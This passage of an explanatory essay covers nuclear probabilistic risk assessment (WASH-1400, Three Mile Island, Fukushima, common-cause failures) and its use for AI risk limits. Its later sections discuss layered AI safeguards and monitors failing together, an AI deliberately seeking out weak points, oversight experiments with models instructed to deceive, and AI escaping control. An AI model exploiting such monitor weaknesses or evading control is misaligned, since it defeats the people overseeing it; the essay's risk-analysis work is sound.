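| One breaks down while the other is out for maintenance | 0.0006 | 3.4 |
| One shared cause disables both | 0.0015 | 8.5 |
| Total | 0.0030 | 17.0 |

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes core damage only if every one of them occurs. In one example, outside power fails, both diesel generators break down and the steam-driven pump fails. The shortest cut sets in the example need only two failures after the loss of outside power. A shared cause disables both generators, and then either the pump fails or power returns too late. Idaho National Laboratory trains analysts to list, for each cut set, the layers of defense that must fail before the core is damaged.

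Engineers can use the same arithmetic to compare improvements. Halving each diesel's chance of breaking down would reduce the frequency of core damage from this initiating event by about a third. Larger batteries that halved the chance of restoring power too late would reduce it by about 40%.

Near misses sometimes resemble these combinations of failures. The NRC lists a 1993 case in which a diesel generator and a steam-driven pump failed at the same time while another diesel generator was out for maintenance.

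A real PRA covers many initiating events and far more equipment. According to the NRC, analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1998–2013* attributes more than 70% of the overall risk at some American plants to blackouts.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs come mostly from ordinary operation, because reactors lose outside power, and diesel generators fail to start, much more often than cores melt. Johnson and Ma counted 43 losses of outside power at American reactors from 2009 to 2023, including those at reactors already shut down. Weather caused a third of them, and faults in the plants' switchyards caused another third. The time needed to restore power averages less than four hours after grid failures but more than 44 hours after losses caused by weather.

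Ma used industry records from 1998 to 2024 of how often generators had to start, how long they ran and how often they failed. Analysts normally take their inputs from related tables that Idaho National Laboratory prepares for these calculations. They estimate the chance of human error from the operators' training and procedures and the conditions the operators would face.

Averages can hide large differences between plants. Johnson and Ma's fitted range for how often a plant loses outside power runs from about once in 730 years to once in 14 years. Analysts therefore use a range of values for each uncertain input, often by repeating the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values, and they report a range of core damage frequencies as well as an average.

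### From core damage to harm

The worked example stops at core damage, as a Level 1 PRA does. A Level 2 PRA estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how soon. If the containment failed in one of every ten core damage accidents, the example's 17 accidents per million reactor-years would lead to 1.7 large releases. A Level 3 PRA estimates the deaths, illnesses and economic losses that would follow.

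The results become less certain at each level. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, engineers understand a plant's safety systems well but know less about how melting fuel would behave and how the containment would respond. Harm to people also depends on the wind. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) describes Level 1 analyses of American plants as mature, but only a few plants have a Level 3 analysis, and most of those are old.

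### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers needed more than twenty years to make believable calculations of the chance of a reactor accident. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran Hanford's reactors, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. After eight months, the company found that it couldn't produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and Bartel adds that the statisticians didn't know the reactors and the engineers didn't know statistics.

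In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, published alarming estimates of what a worst-case accident would do, but it had no good way to say how unlikely one was. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability, because doing so would suggest that it could be known.

An update in 1965 predicted even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. The AEC hoped to put these consequences in perspective by including their probability, and a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognized that this was absurd, attributed much of the error to failures with a shared cause, and did not publish the update.

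In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Two years later it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a reactor has thousands of safety components. Rasmussen used fault trees, which engineers had developed for the Minuteman missile, and had more than 50 people to help. The NRC published their *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

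The press release put the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

Rasmussen's team estimated that accidents would be more frequent than experts had expected, but that most would do less harm than expected. Designers had worried most about a large break in the cooling system, but the team found that small leaks and station blackouts were also important.

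Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In September 1978 they praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They found that the data were often too sparse, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures and had dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. They also judged that the executive summary, the part most people read, described the study badly and made reactors look safer than the evidence showed.

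Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television program, that the reviewers had no reason to think Rasmussen's estimate of the risk was either too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report for the electricity industry, argued that the estimates were probably too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four.

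On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall estimate of accident risk unreliable. Newspapers reported that it had revoked its support for the study. But the policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979) supported wider use of PRA. The NRC let its staff use the study's figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

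In the worked example, if the plant lost outside power three times as often as assumed, its core damage frequency would be three times as high, but shared failures of the diesels would still matter most. Analysts can therefore be badly wrong about the total and still learn where a plant is weak, unless they have left out an important sequence or their errors affect some sequences much more than others.

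### Three Mile Island

Less than ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but the backup pumps delivered no water because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.

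The operators thought the valve had closed because the control panel indicated that it had. They misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. The water boiled, and part of the core melted. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. Some radioactive gas escaped, but nobody outside the plant received a significant dose.

The open valve amounted to a small leak. After a large break, the pressure drops enough for low-pressure pumps to flood the core quickly. A small leak can leave the pressure too high for those pumps, so the reactor depends on others that deliver less water at higher pressure. Preparing for the largest break therefore didn't prepare the plant for every smaller one.

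Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as a likely route to core damage, but it had not predicted this accident. It had studied only two reactors, one of them the same general type as Three Mile Island's but from another manufacturer. Its analysis included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. Still, the accident made the study look much more useful than it had in January. The NRC and the industry paid for new work on human error, fires and earthquakes, and the NRC's advisers asked it to decide how safe a reactor should be.

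### How safe is safe enough

The NRC set its safety goals in August 1986, after several years of drafts and trials. Their general aim is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records the two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
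- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

These come to about one prompt death per two million people per year and one cancer death per 500,000. Checking them directly requires a Level 3 PRA, with all its uncertainty, so in 1982 the NRC proposed a simpler limit of one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. It left this limit out of the 1986 policy, but in June 1990 it called a core damage frequency below that level a "very useful subsidiary benchmark." If all 93 reactors in Ma's study were at the benchmark, the United States could expect a core damage accident about once a century.

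Many countries are stricter, especially for new plants. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, collected national targets. These are some regulators' highest acceptable core damage frequencies, per reactor-year:

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| China, South Korea | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
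| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figures are limits in Hungary and the Netherlands but objectives in the United States, China and South Korea. Finland has an objective for existing plants and a limit for new ones. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Many countries also have targets for large releases, often ten times lower than those for core damage, so that plants can't rely on preventing accidents and neglect containment.

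### What a calculated frequency leaves out

All these targets apply to calculated rather than observed frequencies. No reactor has run for 10,000 years, so a plant meets a target when its analysts' model produces a low enough frequency. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, critics complained that such estimates were much lower than the world's accident record suggested.

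Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a core damage accident would happen about once per million reactor-years at full power. According to the National Research Council, TEPCO's analysis covered only failures that began inside the plant and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power and led to meltdowns in three reactors. TEPCO had considered blackouts, but it analyzed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighboring one could supply power. During the accident, the reactors next to those three had no power to supply. American experience also suggests that the assumption is risky, because 13 of the 43 losses of outside power in Johnson and Ma's study came from six incidents that each affected several reactors at one site.

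TEPCO may have calculated the chance of failures inside the plant correctly, but its figure didn't include the hazard that destroyed three reactors. An analyst can account for uncertainty about a pump's failure rate by using a wide range, but the range for the final estimate still won't reflect any accident sequence the analyst left out.

For this reason, regulators don't let a good PRA result replace the older methods. The NRC decided in 1990 not to make numerical targets a condition for a license because the uncertainties were too large. A plant still has to withstand the accidents on the fixed list. Defense in depth gives some protection against accidents that nobody foresaw. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material even though no analyst had predicted how the core would melt.

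PRA can reveal gaps in the fixed list. Designers had long planned for the loss of outside power, but they generally assumed that at least one backup generator would start. Rasmussen's team found that losing both outside power and every backup generator, known as a station blackout, was too likely to ignore. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to be able to withstand one.

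## Nuclear risk limits and methods applied to AI

Stuart Russell wants governments to treat AI much as they treat nuclear plants, by deciding how rare a disaster must be and then making developers prove that their systems meet the limit. Both steps have been hard for nuclear regulators, who spent years settling on limits and still don't rely on calculated risks alone. Both are harder for AI, because the limit on the risk of human extinction has to be far lower than the limit for meltdowns, and the methods for calculating AI risk are much cruder.

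### Russell's calculation

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell took one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is worse, so he put its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

He didn't say how large he thought the actual risk was, but his figures imply one in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about the same annual risk.

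Russell explained his reasoning more fully on a podcast, The Diary Of A CEO:

- Society accepts a chance of about one in a million per year that a nuclear plant will melt down, and some plants get down to one in ten million.
- Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so its limit should be lower than what the best plants achieve.
- People already live with a natural risk of extinction, for example from giant asteroids. Russell guessed that there had been about half a dozen extinction-level events, or one every 500 million years.
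- A reasonable limit between those two figures is one in 100 million per year. Russell would apply it to losing control of AI as well as to extinction.

The asteroid figure is rough. Geologists usually count five great mass extinctions in the past 540 million years, which is closer to one every 100 million years, and asteroids probably didn't cause most of them.

On the podcast, Russell compared his limit with a 25% chance of extinction, which he attributed to the heads of AI companies, and said they were off by a factor of millions. His limit is per year, but the 25% is not, so the size of the gap depends on the period the risk covers. The risk would be 25 million times the limit if it all fell in a single year, about 2.8 million times if spread over ten years, and about 290,000 times if spread over a century. Russell also called the 25% a "seat of the pants guess," so these multiples are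 no more reliable than that guess.

### How the limit compares with nuclear targets

No country in the survey by Gordon and colleagues has a core damage target as strict as one in ten million per reactor-year. The strictest targets, such as India's and the Netherlands', are one in a million, and Gordon and colleagues describe one in 100,000 as a common benchmark. The American target is a thousand times looser than the figure Russell gave in the newspaper interview. Japanese utilities calculate that their operating reactors have core damage frequencies of roughly one in 100,000 to one in a million.

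The survey does list one in ten million, but for events worse than a meltdown. India uses it as a limit on large early releases of radioactive material caused by faults inside a plant at full power. Owners of Swedish plants use it as an objective for large releases, and the British regulator uses it as an objective for accidents that kill 100 people. Russell's one in a million is therefore closer to actual practice, and he also uses that figure in Koch's article *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*.

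Correcting the meltdown figure barely weakens Russell's argument, because a meltdown is a poor starting point for setting an extinction limit. The meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, did the public no significant harm. If the acceptable meltdown rate were one in 10,000 per year and extinction only had to be ten to a hundred times rarer, the extinction limit would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, which almost nobody would accept as low enough.

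Some nuclear regulators have rules that become stricter as the number of deaths rises. In the Netherlands, the yearly chance of an accident that kills n people, where n is more than 10, must not exceed

1/(1,000 × n²)

Under the Dutch limits, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The limit for 100 deaths is one in ten million per year. Russell's one in 100 million is the limit for an accident that kills about 316 people.

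The table extends three nuclear rules to the deaths of 8 billion people. No regulator intended them for this.

| Rule | Implied limit on extinction, per year |
|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| NRC's principle that a plant may add 0.1% to existing risks, applied to Russell's asteroid figure | 1 in 500 billion |
| British objective for 100 deaths, keeping the expected number of deaths the same | 1 in 800 trillion |
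| Dutch limit | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

By these standards Russell's limit is lenient, though it looks strict if one considers only the risk to each person. A yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million gives everyone that chance of dying, a fiftieth of what the NRC's goals allow for prompt deaths among a plant's neighbors. Whether the limit is lenient or strict depends on whether a regulator treats the loss of everyone at once as worse than the same number of separate deaths, and nuclear practice doesn't settle that for extinction.

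The lower limits would also be impossible to check. The AEC rejected an estimate of one in 10 quadrillion even for a reactor, whose parts engineers could test.

### Compton and the burning atmosphere

Physicists may have set a limit on the risk of extinction once before. By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had considered what he called the "terrible possibility" that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion could make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. He discussed this with Arthur Compton, who hosted Fermi's experiment in Chicago later that year.

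The story became widely known through a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Later accounts give different odds of disaster. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on controlling powerful AI, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. Nautilus also describes a limit that Compton set in advance, while the other two describe the result of a calculation.

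Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Oppenheimer's laboratory, said the calculations had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible," according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He had been a little less firm soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it was "extremely unlikely," according to Time.

Bethe's account fits the physics better. The physicists calculated whether burning air would gain heat faster than it lost it. As with a reactor's k, the result shows whether the reaction would sustain itself or die out, so it isn't a frequency. A number like three in a million could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and it is hard to see how they could have calculated that. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, did not know they were wrong about lithium-7.

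If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was 300 times Russell's yearly limit, but it applied to a single test. Compton also thought he had a reason to take some risk, because Germany might build the bomb first. Even so, he told Buck that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant," the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They studied a plan in which a weaker AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They proposed estimating the constant from how often such oversight fails in tests. They acknowledge that their tests were simplified and that they instructed models to deceive instead of studying models that did so on their own.

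The constant covers only one attempt at control. If every attempt has the same probability p of failing, the chance of keeping control through n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt carried a 1% risk of losing control, people would have a 37% chance of keeping control through 100 attempts. A limit like Compton's therefore does little to constrain the total risk unless somebody also limits how often developers take that risk. Tegmark and his colleagues suggest that good policy could reduce that frequency considerably.

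### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Regulators can't observe a one-in-100-million risk, so they need something they can measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the options:

- A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules above 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.
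- A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Developers can test for it.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

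A risk threshold is the most principled kind because it concerns what people care about, but it is also the hardest to apply. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a risk threshold, working out which capabilities would push risk above it, and then testing models for those capabilities.

Suppose a regulator rules that an AI model may add at most one in 10,000 to the annual chance that criminals shut down a national power grid. Suppose also that 20 groups try every year, an attack takes four steps, and a group without AI has a 3% chance of completing each step. One group's chance of success is then 0.03⁴, or about one in 1.2 million, and the chance that any of the 20 succeeds in a given year is about one in 62,000.

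If a model raised a group's chance at one of the steps from 3% to 30%, the total risk would rise tenfold. The increase would be about 1.5 in 10,000, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, the model could raise the chance at that step to no more than about 21%. That figure is the capability threshold, and a company could check whether a model exceeds it by measuring how often people manage the step with the model's help. A model above the threshold would need safeguards. Safeguards that stopped nine of every ten groups from using this model would reduce its added risk to about 0.15 in 10,000.

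The main advantage of starting from risk is consistency. A company that picks capability thresholds by intuition may unknowingly accept a far higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has built a profitable model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

But a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has a reason to estimate low. Somebody also has to decide how far a model's benefits justify its risks. A general-purpose model may help doctors and programmers as well as criminals, and a limit set without considering those benefits might block models that would save more lives than they endangered. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to weigh benefits against risks, but they want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds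 anyway.

They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so unreliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) describes a similar compromise, a staff proposal to judge changes to individual plants using thresholds of one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for large early releases, alongside the agency's other safety requirements.

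Other industries also use two limits instead of one. In Britain, the risk a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between the two, the owner must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, a second limit could keep a company working on safety after it had met the minimum. However, critics of the British rule find its key phrase, "reasonably practicable," too vague.

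### What the rules require now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for when severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found soon afterward that three companies had published policies with capability thresholds, but no company seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. More companies have published safety frameworks since.

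The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it and build the most advanced models both to estimate the risks to society and to model how the harm could come about (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and the paper finds no agreement on what they are. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also leaves the details of risk assessment largely open. Regulators therefore have no standard way to get a number they could compare with a limit like Russell's.

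Outside reviewers can't easily supply a numerical risk estimate either. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but "low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in 100 million, and Russell would accept only the second.

### Adapting PRA to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a method for producing such numbers. They had to adapt the nuclear method, which starts from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these and look up how often each one fails. Developers also keep changing their models, so past failure rates may not apply to the next version, and a capable AI system might find ways around its safeguards that analysts hadn't anticipated.

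The method therefore starts from the features of an AI system that could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues sort these into capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, tools and access, and the parts of society the system could affect. Analysts go through the categories in order so that they also consider dangers people don't already talk about. They look for harm from incompetence as well as from competence. For instance, an AI agent with access to hospital records might delete them by mistake or skillfully help someone steal them.

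Next, the analysts trace how each hazard could cause harm. They work forward from what the system can do and backward from the harm, much as nuclear engineers do with event trees and fault trees. For the hospital agent, they might identify several theoretical ways to reach confidential records, then test which ones the agent can use.

Finally, they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Because they have no long record of failures, they choose a broad range, such as "between 1% and 10%." They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

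Broad bands reflect analysts' uncertainty, but that uncertainty grows quickly when the bands are multiplied. If an accident requires four steps and each has a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of all four is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. That range extends from Russell's limit for extinction to the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Analysts could still use such results to decide which danger to address first, if the ranges don't overlap too much, but not to show that an AI system meets Russell's limit.

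### Measuring more than capability

Most published estimates of AI risk don't include a probability of harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that companies mostly measure what their models can do. In the power-grid example, a company that reported only the 30% success rate on one step would have told regulators nothing about the number of criminal groups, the other three steps or the damage from an attack. Touzet, of the nonprofit SaferAI, and her colleagues want developers to combine detailed scenarios with estimates of the likelihood and harm at each step.

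They also warn against treating the steps as independent. Suppose one in a hundred criminal groups is expert and has a 50% chance of success at each step, while the others have about 2.5%. The average for each step is still 3%, and multiplying that average across all four steps gives a one in 1.2 million chance of completing them. But an expert group completes all four about 6% of the time, so the average chance across all groups is actually about one in 1,600. Multiplying the averages gives a result that is too low by a factor of about 770, even though each average is correct.

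A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, and analysts can update it after a test or a real incident. Jackson and colleagues compare a proposal to set risk thresholds using these networks with one that estimates risk scenario by scenario. The networks handle dependence better but need many more numbers. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 probabilities, most of which analysts would have to get from experts.

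The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It focuses on cyberattacks, some forms of losing control of AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Open questions include how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to judge the quality of a risk model, and who should build and check it. The report recommends independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which gives some people more detail than others.

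### Guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle risk. All five combine probabilities with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Nuclear regulators, for example, use a fixed list of accidents. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. In one version, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. For the most severe harms, developers would also have to show that certain failures could not happen.

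Today's AI developers can rarely offer that kind of guarantee. An engineer can calculate whether a containment building will withstand a given pressure because people designed the building and know its materials. Nobody can yet deduce from the numbers inside an AI model what the model will never do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. Bengio's Scientist AI is one attempt to build such a system.

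Some proposals avoid calculating a probability by banning certain risks. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of limiting how often anyone may use them. Such a ban is easier to apply to an action than to an outcome. A regulator could forbid a company to release a model that copies itself without permission, but forbidding the company to cause extinction would again raise the question of how sure it has to be that its model won't do so.

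### Whether rough numbers are worth having

Jackson and colleagues point out that PRA works best when engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail, which is hard to do for general-purpose AI. Such a system can do a huge variety of things in places its developers never considered, so the list of failures has no obvious end. Critics might reasonably add that if the most important scenario is missing and the probabilities for the others are guesses, the final number will only make ignorance look scientific. The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* had that effect on many readers.

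Even rough numbers have an advantage over a general statement that a model is safe, because other people can see where they came from. In the power-grid example, a critic might argue that a group's chance of success at each of the other three steps is 10%, not 3%. That would make the model's added risk 37 times higher, raising it from 1.5 in 10,000 to about 54 in 10,000. The two sides would still disagree, but they would know which three steps to study.

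The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of nuclear power, objected that published risk studies covered only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel that plants store in pools is also dangerous. Anyone could check this objection against the studies' stated scope. Some regulators and plant owners now count the pools. The Czech plant owner includes them in its objective for large early releases, and the Swiss regulator has an objective for fuel damage in general.

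This defense of rough numbers works only if companies publish their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues find that AI safety assessments often leave important assumptions undocumented. Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of how criminals could use a model might help them do it. Companies could partly solve this by giving auditors full access and the public a summary, but outside critics could then challenge much less than they can in a published nuclear study.

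AI analysts also have fewer chances than nuclear engineers to discover their mistakes. Diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to correct a bad estimate of the failure rate within a few years. AI analysts can use tests and minor incidents to correct some of the numbers in a risk model, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but they can't measure how often a superintelligent system would escape control, because no such system exists to test.

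Russell thinks quantitative risk assessment is impossible for today's language models because nobody understands how they work, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an account of an online talk. He still wants developers to prove, before releasing a system, that its risk is below one in 100 million per year. He says companies answer that they don't know how to meet such a requirement, so governments shouldn't impose one. Russell compares these companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers, can't explain why the birds sometimes eat the passengers, and asks regulators to stop demanding guarantees.

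On the podcast, Russell denied that his limit was a ban, but if regulators applied it to every advanced model, it would effectively ban those built with present methods. A narrower rule might cover only systems that could plausibly escape control, but regulators would then have to agree on a capability threshold after all. Either way, Russell would place the burden of proof on developers. If a company's estimate of the risk ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, it would have to wait until it could rule out the higher figure.

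## Random failures, shared failures and failures an AI seeks out

A developer could try to meet a limit as strict as Russell's by stacking safeguards. Suppose an AI system has three: training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks its answers, and a second AI model that monitors its actions. If each fails in one of every 100 dangerous situations, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is

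0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would reduce it to one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This shared cause disables them in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of dangerous situations, or one in 1,000. The other failures coincide by chance in less than one in a million. All three safeguards therefore fail together about a thousand times as often as the developer expected, and adding a fourth with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

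Bye (2026) points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while controlling a nuclear plant requires failure rates of around one in a million. Five AI systems that each failed 6% of the time would meet that requirement if they failed independently, since 0.06⁵ is about 0.8 in a million. But if 10% of each system's failures were shared by all of them, they would all fail together at least once in 167 times, however many systems the plant added.

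These calculations also assume that nobody is trying to make the safeguards fail. A person or an AI system that searches for a weak point may be able to make a very rare failure happen almost every time.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

In the earlier example of two diesel generators, a shared cause accounted for half the chance of losing both. Analysts doing a PRA look for such causes by identifying groups of parts that might fail together. According to NRC guidance, the parts in such a group are usually similar in task, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings.

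Analysts then count how many parts each past failure disabled. In a group of m parts, the share of failures that disabled exactly k of them is

αₖ = nₖ/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failures that disabled k parts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the results for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start. About 1.1% of failures disable both pumps. The share is 1.5% for errors in design or manufacturing, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as smoke or heat.

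American plants had 164 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data. Ma and colleagues think meaningful estimates may require a new method.

At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the shared cause was a fire started by a candle. On March 22, 1975, workers were sealing a hole where new cables passed through a wall of the room below the control room. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that air pressure was higher on one side of the wall, so the workers held a candle flame near a temporary seal to check for leaks. The polyurethane seal caught fire, and the fire spread to the cables.

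The cables burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the fire damaged circuits in both the plant's redundant safety divisions and that lights on the control panel gave false indications. The operators lowered the reactor's pressure so that a pump from the plant's ordinary water system could cool the core.

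The failure rates of the emergency pumps did not matter, because the fire destroyed the cables that powered and controlled them. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, concludes that one cause can defeat several defense-in-depth barriers. According to an NRC brochure, regulators had published guidance thirteen months before the fire saying that safety circuits should be independent. After the fire, the NRC introduced new rules on preventing, detecting and putting out fires.

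At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency power supplies. The plant's batteries were meant to last up to eight hours while staff restored power, but that took nine days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*.

If one earthquake can cut off both outside power and backup power, an analyst can't simply multiply the chances of losing each. Four generators that each fail 3% of the time would all fail together less than once in a million times if their failures were unrelated. But a single flood could disable all four, and adding more generators would help little if the water could reach those too. Engineers therefore try to keep backups apart and make them different from one another, for example by backing up digital safety equipment with analog equipment.

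### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers can similarly use models from different companies to check one another, but this works only as far as the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

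| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goel and others, which found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. If the trend continues, replacing old models with better ones would reduce the number of errors, but more of the remaining errors would be shared.

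Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the agreement. For a safeguard, it makes little difference whether two models fail together because they were trained similarly or because the same problem misleads both. But the 60% comes from quiz questions, so it can't simply replace the 10% in the opening example.

In another of their experiments, one model graded the others. It overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more. An AI monitor could also miss another model's errors if it makes the same ones.

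Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% of applicants would get none.

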